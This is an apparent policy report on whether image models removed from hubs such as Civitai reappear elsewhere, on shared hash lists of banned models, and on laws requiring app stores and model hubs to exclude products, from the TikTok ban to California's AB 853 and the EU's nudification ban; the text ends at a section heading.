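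Hugging Face is the one case where there is still time to build in safeguards. Competition authorities can attach conditions to a merger and appoint a trustee to monitor them, so they could make NVIDIA's promises binding. If they do, they should word the promise about uploading and downloading to allow removals under published safety rules, and require the hub to apply those rules equally to NVIDIA's own models. The trustee could check this by comparing how long the hub took to act on reports about NVIDIA's models and about everyone else's. A hub that removed a rival's model for a fault it tolerated in its owner's would also be distorting competition, which gives a competition authority a reason to act even if it considers safety outside its remit.

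## Measuring where removed models go

Displacement occurs when removed models, or their users, reappear on another platform. It reduces the benefit of a removal. A woman whose face appears in fake nudes gains little if Civitai deletes the add-on used to make them and people then download the same file from Hugging Face.

### A simple measure

The effect of a set of removals depends on how many of the models come back and how much people then use them:

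**net reduction in use = 1 − d × r**

Here d is the share of removed models that reappear, and r is the use of those models after they reappear, relative to their use before removal. Suppose 40 percent of the models reappear (d = 0.4) and get a quarter of their former use (r = 0.25). Then d × r is 0.1, so use has fallen by 90 percent. If 80 percent reappear and people use them as much as before (d = 0.8, r = 1), use has fallen by only 20 percent. Publicity about a ban could push r above 1 by making the surviving copies more popular than the originals were.

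The formula works only if the removed models were about equally popular, or if d takes their popularity into account. Suppose a hub removes 100 models that together had 100,000 downloads a month. Thirty reappear elsewhere. Those thirty used to have 80,000 of the downloads, and their copies now have 20,000. If d is the share of models that reappear, 0.3, the formula gives a reduction of 92.5 percent. The actual reduction is 80 percent, which the formula gives if d is the reappearing models' share of former downloads, 0.8.

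Even then, the result is probably too optimistic. People who downloaded a model before the ban can keep using it, and others may switch to a different model or train their own.

### The Monet study

No study of model hubs seems to have measured both d and r. The most ambitious attempt to trace models from one hub to another is *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, September 2026). *Monet* looked for image models whose own pages advertise services that hubs prohibit or restrict, and it calls such a model a Monet.

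The researchers began with the policies of seven hubs: Civitai, Hugging Face, LiblibAI, ModelScope, SeaArt, Shakker and TensorArt. An eighth site, CivArchive, has no content policy. It catalogues models from other hubs, and most of its entries link to files stored elsewhere. The researchers sorted everything that any of the seven policies restricted into ten categories, chose 99 search terms to match, and searched all eight sites.

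The searches produced 42,906 candidates. Based on their pages, GPT-5 classified 28,948 of them as text-to-image models, and 23,947 of those as advertising a restricted service.

Two experts checked a random sample of 500 from each stage. GPT-5 labeled 92 percent of the first sample and 90 percent of the second correctly. In the second sample, about one in eight of its "harmful" labels was wrong. In one case, GPT-5 mistook a page's warning against using a model for political manipulation for an advertisement.

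The total is the number of listings, since the researchers counted each version of a model and each copy on another hub separately. They regard it as a lower bound because a keyword search misses models whose pages avoid the usual words.

However, the definition of harm is very broad. About 76 percent of the listings involved sex or nudity, and 38 percent involved intellectual property, such as an add-on that draws someone else's cartoon character. The largest subcategory, with 17,499 listings, was sexualised poses, angles and props. Only three of the seven hubs restrict such content, and Civitai, which had the most listings, does not. Many of these models draw fictional characters and don't break the rules of the hubs that host them. Only 935 listings, or 4 percent, offered the likeness of a real person, although GPT-5 tended to miss unfamiliar names.

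Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the models with harmful prompts. On prompts that matched a model's advertised purpose, the images averaged 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 3.07 for the general-purpose models they were based on. Someone who loses a specialised model may therefore get much the same result from the general-purpose one, unless they want a particular person's face. The formula would still count the removal as successful.

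### Two percentages and their denominators

The study's two main figures on displacement are the share of models that hubs mirror (40.76 percent) and the share that remains available after a ban (11.99 percent), but neither is d.

| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 40.76% | 9,760 of 23,947 listings | Listings that are labelled as copies, including everything on CivArchive |
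| 9.2% | 1,442 of 15,629 listings | The same, without CivArchive |
| 11.99% | 997 of 8,318 listings | CivArchive entries whose originals are gone from Civitai |
| d | Unknown | Removed models that reappear, out of all removed models |

All 8,318 CivArchive entries are copies because the site exists to copy models. Without them, the share of copies falls from two-fifths to less than a tenth. More than half of the remaining copies are on SeaArt, which labels 93 percent of its listings in the study as copies.

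The 997 models are 11.99 percent of CivArchive's entries but only 4 percent of all the listings, although the paper's abstract presents the 11.99 percent as a share of all the models. Calculating d requires dividing 997 by the number of such models that Civitai had removed, which the study does not report. For example, d would be 0.8 if Civitai had removed 1,250 and 0.1 if it had removed 10,000. The study also treats all 997 as banned, though some uploaders may have withdrawn their own models.

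The figure does show that a ban on one hub left at least 997 models within reach of anybody who knew where to look.

### The surge on CivArchive

On 23 April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content. Wang and colleagues found that new listings across the eight sites peaked that month. CivArchive had 62 percent of the month's new listings, and 79 percent of CivArchive's were dated 24 April and came from Civitai. The researchers don't give a count for that day, but their percentages imply at least 577 entries. Civitai gained 451 listings in all of April and 446 in May.

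They describe this as a mass migration and suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of platform. But the entries on CivArchive are copies, which someone other than the developer may have made. Hundreds of entries in a day look more like a bulk import than hundreds of developers deciding to move at once. *CivitAIArchive*, a page in the software directory AlternativeTo that seems to use the site's own description, says CivArchive was launched to preserve models after Civitai abruptly removed them. If CivArchive opened that week, the surge may be its first batch of copies.

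The steady numbers on Civitai fit this explanation, since developers who had moved away would have stopped uploading there. They are weaker evidence that the new rules had no effect. Most of the listings in the study were of types Civitai still allowed, and the researchers searched the hubs long after the rules changed, so they would have missed anything Civitai had already deleted.

It matters to a hub considering a ban whether developers leave or archivists copy the old models while developers stay. Developers who leave will release their future models somewhere with weaker rules, but the hub keeps its influence over new models from those who stay.

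CivArchive's download figures can't show how much people use the copies, because the site probably repeats counts from the original pages. Its entries average 23,023 downloads, against 1,549 on Civitai, and the archive is unlikely to be that much more popular than the hub it copies. Nearly a third of its entries have no direct download link, and the study's most popular model, with 19 million downloads, is a CivArchive entry for a model from SeaArt. If so, calculating r from these counts would compare the originals with themselves.

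### Re-uploads to Hugging Face

A month after the April rules, Civitai went further and banned all models of real people, under pressure from payment firms. It gave uploaders a short period before deleting their models, and by then its users were already organising on Discord, a chat service, to save them. The ban may therefore have hurt the makers of non-consensual pornography less than the headline of 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* suggests.

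404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Ordinary users had downloaded them from Civitai and reuploaded them, some with software that transferred models in batches. The reporter could identify the copies because two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had recorded the name, address and file hash of each deleted model. Their records showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models.

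These numbers put d at roughly 0.1, the nearest thing to a real estimate for any model hub. This is a minimum, because the reporter looked for copies on only one hub and found them through only one archive. If the copied models were of average popularity, a d of 0.1 means that use fell by 90 percent, even if every copy was as popular as its original. But archivists have good reason to save the most popular models first. If the copied tenth had accounted for 60 percent of downloads, use could have fallen by as little as 40 percent.

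*Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study, provides a baseline from before the ban that could help to answer this. It identified nearly 35,000 deepfake models in December 2024. Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, or about 430 times each on average. It was adding almost 2,400 a month. At that rate, it would have had about 46,000 by the end of May 2025, reasonably close to the number it then deleted.

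On Hugging Face, the same researchers found only 197 models of identifiable people. Part of the rise from 197 to more than 5,000 comes from the way they counted. They examined only models with at least ten downloads a month and "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in the name, and many of the re-uploads would not have met both conditions. Estimating r would require comparing downloads of the 5,000 copies with earlier downloads of the same models on Civitai, which nobody appears to have done.

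*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a later count of more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched suggestive search terms. The paper first appeared in 2025, but this search dates from May 2026. Comparing the total with Oxford's can't show that the ban worked, because the search terms also find pornographic models that don't depict a particular person.

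The other count comes from 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where people ask strangers to make sexual images for them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected posts from the board over 41 days in early 2026. Of the models that users shared through one archive site, 63 percent had disappeared from their original hub at least once but could still be downloaded. This figure isn't d either, because the researchers started with models that were still in circulation and so could not have sampled any that vanished completely after removal.

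### Whether friction reduces use

A ban might still reduce harm if the copies are harder to find, because some people will give up. Kamachee and colleagues make this argument against the view that restrictions are pointless once a model is public. They cite research on film and music piracy, which found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although determined users could still find the files.

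Piracy is an imperfect comparison. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, but there is no legal way to buy fake nudes of a classmate. Without a legal alternative, some people might search harder and others might lose interest. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many of those who make such images are minors with little technical skill, and a small obstacle might well stop them.

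The paper also offers evidence from image models. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users complained that it was poor at nudity. Searches of Civitai found 37,075 sexual models based on the first generation of Stable Diffusion and 186 based on the second, a ratio of about 200 to 1. But the second generation was unpopular for other uses too. The paper's ratios of sexual to other models imply that the first generation also led by about 80 to 1 in non-sexual models, so filtering explains a factor of about two and a half. The first generation also remained available, so people who wanted explicit pictures could keep using it.

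Evidence from forums is less encouraging. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in posts about tools and models on 4chan in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban on real people, and suggests that sharing may have moved there. But Civitai also closed its site to British visitors on 25 July, according to a source listed in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), and the rise may also have come from those visitors looking for a substitute. Monthly totals can't separate the effects of the two events.

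Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used a stronger method, but they studied images rather than models. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and within a week MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake pornography site, closed after losing a service provider. The researchers tracked posts on 4chan and two other forums for 48 weeks. To estimate what would have happened without these events, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of the same forum's sections for other kinds of pornography, chosen to follow the deepfake section closely before the closure.

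Activity rose above the control on all three forums and stayed there. It should have fallen below the control if the closure had reduced deepfakes overall. On one forum, however, the increase had begun before either event, so something else also contributed, perhaps better software.

The study measures gains on three surviving forums without subtracting what was lost when MrDeepfakes closed, so it gives no net figure and does not show that the closure achieved nothing. The two unnamed forums were already larger than MrDeepfakes, which had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that research on other online bans is mixed, with some communities shrinking and others regrouping elsewhere.

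Whom people choose to target also limits what a ban on celebrity models can do. Cui and colleagues estimated that 56 percent of the sexual deepfakes they found on 4chan showed people who were not celebrities. Few of those people would have had a model on Civitai made to depict them. Someone can animate a single photograph of a neighbour with a general video model, and two-thirds of the videos were made with one such model, Wan. Even if d were zero for Civitai's banned models, most of these victims would have been no safer.

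### How a hub could measure displacement

A hub could track removed models much better than these studies did, because it has data on what it removed and how popular each model was. Before a large removal, it could save each model's hash and its downloads over the previous three months. It could then search other hubs for a random sample of a few hundred removed models, weighted toward popular ones, after one month and again after six.

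Downloads of the copies on other hubs would give an estimate of r, provided those hubs counted downloads in a similar way and didn't carry over old totals. The hub should also track downloads of comparable models that it left up. If these jump after the removal, people have probably switched to those models. If downloads of all models fall at the same time, the removal may have caused less of the decline than it seems.

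Civitai's records would still allow part of this measurement for the 50,000 models it deleted in 2025. An outside researcher could do some of it with the Zurich list.

### Shared lists of banned files

If hubs shared the hashes of models they had removed, each could recognise the others' banned files on upload. Wang and colleagues recommend this, along with shared records of where copies came from. Wagner and Cetinic describe a similar system for pictures, StopNCII, which lets people create hashes of their own intimate images. Participating platforms use these hashes to find and block copies. With models, the hub that removed the file would supply the hash, so victims would not have to obtain it.

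The technology to recognise re-uploaded models already exists. Civitai computes a SHA-256 hash for every model it hosts, and Hugging Face compares uploads with a database of known malware. With Civitai's list of hashes, Hugging Face could have recognised unaltered copies of the 50,000 models on the day someone uploaded them.

Even a slight change to a model gives it an entirely different hash, so a shared list of hashes would miss any altered copy. Hubs would have to compare the weights themselves to catch those copies.

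A list of exact hashes would still be useful, because archivists have a reason to leave files intact. According to AlternativeTo's page, CivArchive uses SHA-256 to match copies from different sources and confirm that they are authentic, so an altered file would no longer match its entry.

Not every site would have to take part. CivArchive is unlikely to join, but a quarter of its entries in the Monet study linked to files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced those links to 3,820 files from only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories holding them had a missing or empty description, so a moderator reading the pages would have learned nothing, but a hash comparison works without descriptions. Some entries also linked to other hosts, so Hugging Face could not have cut off every entry by itself.

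Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. A model that breaks LiblibAI's rule on sexualised poses may be acceptable on Civitai. If every hub automatically blocked whatever any other had removed, the strictest policy would apply everywhere, including rules that a payment firm had imposed. Two of the re-uploaded models that 404 Media found depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well want those for satire.

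Hubs could start a shared list of removed models with those that generate sexual content depicting real people without their consent, since all seven policies in the Monet study restrict likenesses of real people in some way. Each entry should give the reason for the removal and the evidence, so that other hubs can apply their own rules before acting. The list should stay confidential, because people could use a public one to look for the removed files.

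A shared list also spreads mistakes. If one hub wrongly lists a harmless model, the developer could lose access to every participating hub at once and have to appeal to each of them. The hub that listed the model should therefore hear the appeal, and if it reverses its decision, the others should restore any copies they blocked because of the listing.

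## Laws that require platforms to exclude products

Some laws require platforms to exclude a product or face a penalty, whereas a hub that receives another hub's list of banned models can decide which entries to act on. These laws usually go further than the notice and takedown duties described earlier, which let a host wait for a complaint. The table compares six examples, roughly in order of how easily a platform can tell which products to exclude.

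| Measure | Who must act | What the platform must know or check | Penalty | Compliance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TikTok law, from January 2025 | App stores and hosting companies | Whether ByteDance or a subsidiary operates the app | Up to $5,000 per American user | Both stores removed TikTok on time and restored it after official assurances |
| Action against DeepSeek's app, 2025 | DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea; the stores in Germany | In Germany, whether the app's data transfers are lawful | Privacy fines for DeepSeek; possible liability for stores | The app left the stores in Italy and South Korea; no removal reported in Germany |
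| China's rules for AI apps, from 2023 | App stores | Whether the service has a registration and a security assessment | Orders, suspensions and fines under other laws | Apple removed more than 100 apps in 2023 |
| Texas age-verification law, from 2026 | App stores | Each user's age and, for minors, a parent's consent | Up to $10,000 per violation | In force since late May 2026, after a court had blocked it |
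| California's AB 853, from January 2027 | Sites offering model weights or code | Whether a system puts hidden labels in its output; only a hub that knows it doesn't is liable | $5,000 per violation | Not yet in force |
| EU ban on nudification systems, from December 2026 | Providers and professional users; lawyers can argue either way about hubs | Whether a system makes the banned material and has adequate safeguards | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Too early to tell |

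### The TikTok law

Congress passed the TikTok law in April 2024, fearing that the Chinese government could use the app's owner, ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. The law bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating any app that ByteDance or a subsidiary operates, unless ByteDance gives up control of it. The ban took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it.

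A store that broke the law would owe up to $5,000 for each American who got the app or an update as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so updating the app for all of them could have cost a store $850 billion, about nine times Apple's profit in its 2024 financial year.

Apple and Google removed TikTok on the evening of 18 January. They also removed ByteDance's other apps, including the video editor CapCut and Marvel Snap, a card game made by an American studio and published by a ByteDance subsidiary. The stores could identify these apps from their own records of who had submitted each one.

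People who already had TikTok on their phones kept it. The service went dark for less than a day and came back after President-elect Donald Trump promised that companies would face no penalty for supporting it. On his first day as president, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, by which time they had written assurances from Attorney General Pam Bondi. They had reason to be careful, since an executive order cannot repeal a statute and a later government would have had five years to sue.

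The stores complied fully with the law, but only while they thought someone might enforce it. Trump extended the pause in enforcement several times, until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American app in January 2026.

### DeepSeek's app in three countries

In early 2025 several regulators objected to DeepSeek's chatbot app because it sent users' data to China. They relied on general privacy rules because they had no law that named the app.

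Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and why. The app disappeared from both app stores in Italy the next day, and on 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February on the privacy regulator's recommendation. The app returned in late April, after the company revised its privacy policy.

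The Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May to make its data transfers lawful or withdraw its app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The stores then had to decide whether the transfers met European standards. The answer depended on Chinese surveillance law and on contracts the stores had never seen. Neither store is known to have removed the app in response.

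DeepSeek's open-weight models stayed on Hugging Face throughout. This was consistent with the regulators' complaint, because these models can run on a user's own computer without sending prompts to China.

### Registration in China

Since January 2023, China has required app stores to check whether apps that generate or alter text, images, sound or video have completed any security assessment and registration they need. Stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Shortly before further rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. It told developers that such apps needed an official permit.

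Regulators had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and they publish lists of them. Each service must display its registration number, which an app store reviewer can check against the list in a minute or two.

By then, the developer and the regulator have done the harder work of assessing the model, and the store does not need to know the test questions. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. Many of the questions concern politics, because the rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

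A registration number shows only that somebody registered a service, so a store has to match the number to the developer. It also has to test the app occasionally, because the developer can connect it to a different model after approval, as the makers of disguised nudify apps did. Since September 2025, stores must also ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check their documents on how it labels that content.

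China requires games that charge money to have a government licence number, but for years Apple let developers sell games while they waited for one. When Apple ended this practice, it removed 39,000 games on 31 December 2020. The rule was easy to apply, but it excluded unlicensed puzzle games along with games whose content broke Chinese law.

### Age checks in Texas

Age-verification laws allow a product to stay in the store but require the store to keep some users from getting it. Utah passed the first such law for app stores in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. The Texas law requires stores to verify every user's age, link each minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for every download and purchase.

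Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law in December 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect. According to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025), he concluded that it probably violated the First Amendment by restricting speech based on its content. Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) reports that he compared it to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before a teenager could enter, and again before the teenager could buy a book.

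On 28 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, temporarily suspended Pitman's order blocking the law, over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had sued Texas. CCIA's *Appeals Court Pauses Injunction on Texas' App Store Law* (2026) still called the law a likely violation of the First Amendment. A week later the court suspended the order for the whole appeal, describing the law as a way to help parents supervise their children's downloads (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The judges thought Texas would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026).

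On 6 July, the Supreme Court refused to intervene (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026). Texas can enforce the law while the litigation continues, and courts do not appear to have made a final ruling on its constitutionality. Many companies had stopped preparing for the law after Pitman's order. In June, Morrison Foerster urged them to resume preparations promptly (*Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

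Age is a definite fact, but a store can verify it only by asking every adult for proof too. Requiring parents' consent works only if the age ratings they see are accurate, and some nudify apps had ratings that made them available to minors.

### California's rule for model hubs

California's AB 853, enacted in October 2025, contains a rule specifically for model hubs. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform must not "knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" required by the state's AI Transparency Act. The rule applies to websites and applications that offer a generative system's source code or weights for download, whether or not they charge (GovBuddy, *AB 853*, 2025).

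The disclosures are hidden labels in images, video and audio. A label must identify the developer and the system, give the time and date, carry a unique identifier, and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Developers have to add labels only as far as is technically feasible. They must also offer a free tool that reads the labels, and the Act does not limit that duty to what is technically feasible.

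At first the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, an amendment signed on 30 September 2026, removed this threshold with immediate effect, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The enacted version on CalMatters (2026) leaves the rule for hubs unchanged, but many more of the models on a hub now need labels. A student who publishes a small image generator has the same labelling duty as Google. AB 2713, another amendment signed that day, changes only the duties of large online platforms such as social networks, according to the digest on CalMatters.

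AB 853 defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but imposes the duty on a "GenAI system hosting platform", and SB 1000 did not correct the inconsistency. A court would probably treat the two terms as the same. It is less clear whether an add-on counts as a system, since it generates nothing until someone combines it with an image model. Language models that produce only text should be exempt, because the Act does not require labels in text.

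The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) lists developers, large online platforms and camera makers as the possible defendants, but the Act makes any "violator" liable, which would include a hub. A separate clause counts each day as a new violation only for those three groups. A developer who ignored the Act for a year could therefore owe $1.8 million for one system, while a hub might owe $5,000. Hugging Face could face the daily penalty too if a court considered it a "file-sharing platform" with more than two million monthly users, which would make it a large online platform.

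A hub might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's material. Courts have mostly applied it to posts and pictures, and it is uncertain how they would treat model weights.

### What "knowingly" demands

The Act does not define "knowingly", and no court has had reason to interpret it yet. The word usually refers to knowledge of the facts, so a hub would have to know that a particular system leaves out the labels, but would not have to know that this is illegal. The legislature did not add "or should have known", a common phrase that would have made a careless hub liable too.

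Ignorance will not always protect a hub. If someone strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it, American courts often treat this "wilful blindness" as knowledge. In copyright cases against video sites, however, they have generally required knowledge of particular infringing items. The table applies these ideas to a hub, and its entries are predictions rather than settled law.

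| What the hub has | Does it "know"? |
|---|---|
| A model that nobody has tested or reported | Probably not |
| A survey showing that most image models lack labels | Probably not, for any particular model |
| An internal instruction not to test models that staff expect to fail | Possibly, as wilful blindness |
| A report with the model's address and an unlabelled sample | Probably, once staff have been able to check it |
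| A failed test of its own | Yes, unless the test was unreliable |

The last row creates a bad incentive, because a hub that tests its models can become liable for what it finds, while a competitor that does not test has the defence that it did not know. SB 1000 expressly states that developers need not monitor what licensees do with their systems. It has no equivalent provision for hubs, which are protected only by the requirement that they act "knowingly".

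A hub that wanted to comply could ask uploaders whether their system generates images, video or audio, and which tool reads its labels. It could then load the model using the code on its page, generate a few samples and send them to that tool, which the Act makes easier by requiring each developer's tool to accept requests from other programs. If the samples had no label, the hub could give the uploader a deadline to fix the model and then block downloads from California.

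This test is less informative for model weights, because the surrounding code often adds the label. The original release of Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark this way, and users could remove it by editing the script. Researchers at Meta later trained a watermark into the part of an image model that produces the final picture, but further training can remove that too. Even a well-made label may not last once somebody shares the picture. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) acknowledges that common screenshot and compression tools can strip watermarks relatively easily.

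The Consumer Technology Association made a related objection in 2025, complaining that the bill "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available" (quoted in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 853*, 2025). How many models the rule excludes will depend largely on what courts consider technically feasible. If courts decide that no durable label is feasible for a file anyone can edit, hubs may keep nearly all their open-weight models. If they decide that a watermark in the accompanying code is feasible, and therefore compulsory, hubs may have to block thousands of image models whose developers never added one.

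### The EU's ban on nudification systems

The EU also requires hidden labels in AI-generated content, but it places that duty on the developer, not the hub. It is harder to tell who must comply with the EU's newer ban on nudification systems. The European Commission's original draft of November 2025 did not include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU's member governments and the European Parliament both added versions of it to their negotiating positions in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal.

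The AI Act now prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law allows it, for example in police work.

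A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce the material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general-purpose image editor can therefore be illegal even if its developer never intended it to undress people. Most of the models in the audit of Hugging Face's image editors undressed a woman on request, which looks very much like a foreseeable and reproducible outcome.

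The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, prompt filters and ways to report abuse. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, but what is reasonable depends on how they released the system, so a regulator may expect less of a provider that published weights than of one that runs a web app.

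Several nudify apps in the earlier investigations may fall outside the ban because they would only put a woman in a bikini. The preamble excludes realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. It also excludes cartoonish depictions, so the ban would not cover many of the add-ons in the Monet study.

Professional users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a boy who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate may commit a crime under national law without breaking the AI Act. The ban's effect therefore depends mostly on whoever supplies the system.

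### Whether the EU's ban binds a hub

A hub has good arguments that the uploader is the supplier. The AI Act's preamble discusses the duties of providers and deployers, and a provider is normally whoever develops a system and releases it under their own name. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, which an uploader arguably does by publishing it. The Act also preserves the DSA's protection for hosts that do not know about illegal material.

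A hub hosting a weights file can also argue that the ban covers AI systems, while the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. But the preamble's discussion of corrective measures mentions open-source releases, so the legislators evidently didn't mean to exempt everything that people download. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems also doesn't apply to prohibited practices.

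The arguments for binding the hub are stronger for a Space, which is plainly a system because it has an interface, runs on the hub's machines and serves visitors directly. The definition of supplying a system requires a commercial activity, and a regulator could argue that the hub is engaged in one while a hobbyist who uploads for free is not. If the uploader lives outside the EU, the regulator might call Hugging Face's French company the importer. These arguments would be stronger if the hub promoted the Space or charged for the computing.

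The ban probably does not make a hub responsible for every weights file that users upload, but a hub would be unwise to rely on this for a popular Space after someone has shown that the Space undresses people. A detailed notice could in any case remove the hub's protection under the DSA. Hugging Face is the provider of its own models and Spaces, so it has no such defence for them.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Enforcement may be uneven at first. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

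### Which designs platforms could follow

Apple and Google carried out the TikTok ban within hours, but they are not known to have acted on the Berlin commissioner's report about DeepSeek. The threatened penalty was much larger in TikTok's case, which explains part of the difference. Congress had also decided that TikTok was dangerous, whereas the commissioner left the stores to work out whether DeepSeek's data transfers were legal. A Chinese reviewer who checks a registration number relies on someone else's decision, as the stores did with TikTok.

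The EU could make its ban easier to follow in the same way. A regulator could test suspicious systems, hear from their developers, and publish decisions that name each illegal system and give hubs the hash of its file. Hubs would then have a list to enforce, and developers could challenge the regulator in court instead of arguing with a moderator. The list would lag behind new uploads, and altered copies would not match its hashes, so the general standard would still have to apply to developers. Hubs would use that standard mainly to decide which models to test and report.

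Checking a product's name is just as easy when the government has a bad reason for banning it. A Chinese app store reviewer can exclude an unregistered AI service that discusses the Tiananmen massacre as easily as an unregistered one that undresses people in images.

### Free speech and over-removal

Opponents object that, whatever harm these laws prevent, they also cut people off from lawful speech, of which TikTok's users had posted an enormous amount. The Supreme Court still upheld the TikTok law unanimously, because the government's concern about Chinese access to Americans' data did not depend on what anyone said in the app, and because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok. A law that excluded a model because of the opinions in its output would be much harder to defend.

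The dispute in Texas is about the burden on people who want an app. Pitman emphasised that adults must prove their age before downloading a dictionary or a newspaper. Texas replies that parents cannot supervise downloads they never hear about. The appeals judges considered the public interest "clearcut in Texas's favor", but they were deciding only whether the state could enforce the law during the appeal.

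In the preamble, the EU accepts that its ban interferes with freedom of expression but defends it as proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. Someone can still use AI to make a nude painting of an imaginary person or a cartoon of a politician. The free-speech objection is stronger against the safeguards, because a filter strict enough to satisfy a regulator may also block medical pictures and lawful erotica.

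Platforms may also remove more than a law requires. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller for stocking an obscene book, under an ordinance that applied even to sellers who did not know a book's contents. The Court struck down the ordinance, reasoning that booksellers would otherwise stock only the books they had read, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. A hub with three million models could respond to similar liability by hosting only the models it had reviewed.

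AB 853's knowledge requirement largely addresses that concern, because a hub need not remove a model it has never examined. The requirement gives less protection to a model that someone has reported. The hub risks a $5,000 penalty if it keeps the model, so removing it is cheaper even if the report is probably wrong.

California could reduce this pressure with a time limit. Under SB 1000, a developer who learns that a licensee has altered a system so that it breaks the Act can notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. An uploader on a hub has no comparable right. If the legislature protected hubs that gave uploaders the same 96 hours, an uploader could add the missing label, or show that the report was wrong, before losing the page.

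## Deciding which AI safety requirements platforms can enforce

Lawmakers could ask much more of platforms than hidden labels and a ban on nudification systems. The table applies Kraakman's conditions to six candidate requirements. It lists the harm from wrong removals separately because that harm falls on researchers and other lawful users and hardly affects the platform.

| Requirement | Do penalties on wrongdoers fail? | Are platforms' own incentives too weak? | Can a platform prevent the harm? | Cost to the platform | Cost of wrong removals | Verdict |
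|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious code | Usually; attackers hide | Not at the largest platforms | Mostly | Low | Low | Enforce now; set a legal minimum for hubs that don't scan |
| Provenance disclosures | Yes, for small uploaders | Yes | Partly; people lie and strip labels | Low | Low, if uploaders can correct a page | Require a model's ancestry now; test for labels in Spaces first |
| No tools built for NCII | Often; many users are anonymous or minors | Yes | Partly; copies survive | Moderate | Low to moderate | Make searching and removal a legal duty |
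| Published safety framework | Only for developers beyond the law's reach | Yes | It can check that the document exists | Very low | Low, after a warning | Check for the document, not its quality |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Yes; no fine undoes a catastrophe | Yes | Only before the first release | High | High | Only with an outside certificate |
| No derivatives stripped of safeguards | Yes | Yes | No | High | High | No general ban |

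### Malicious code and provenance

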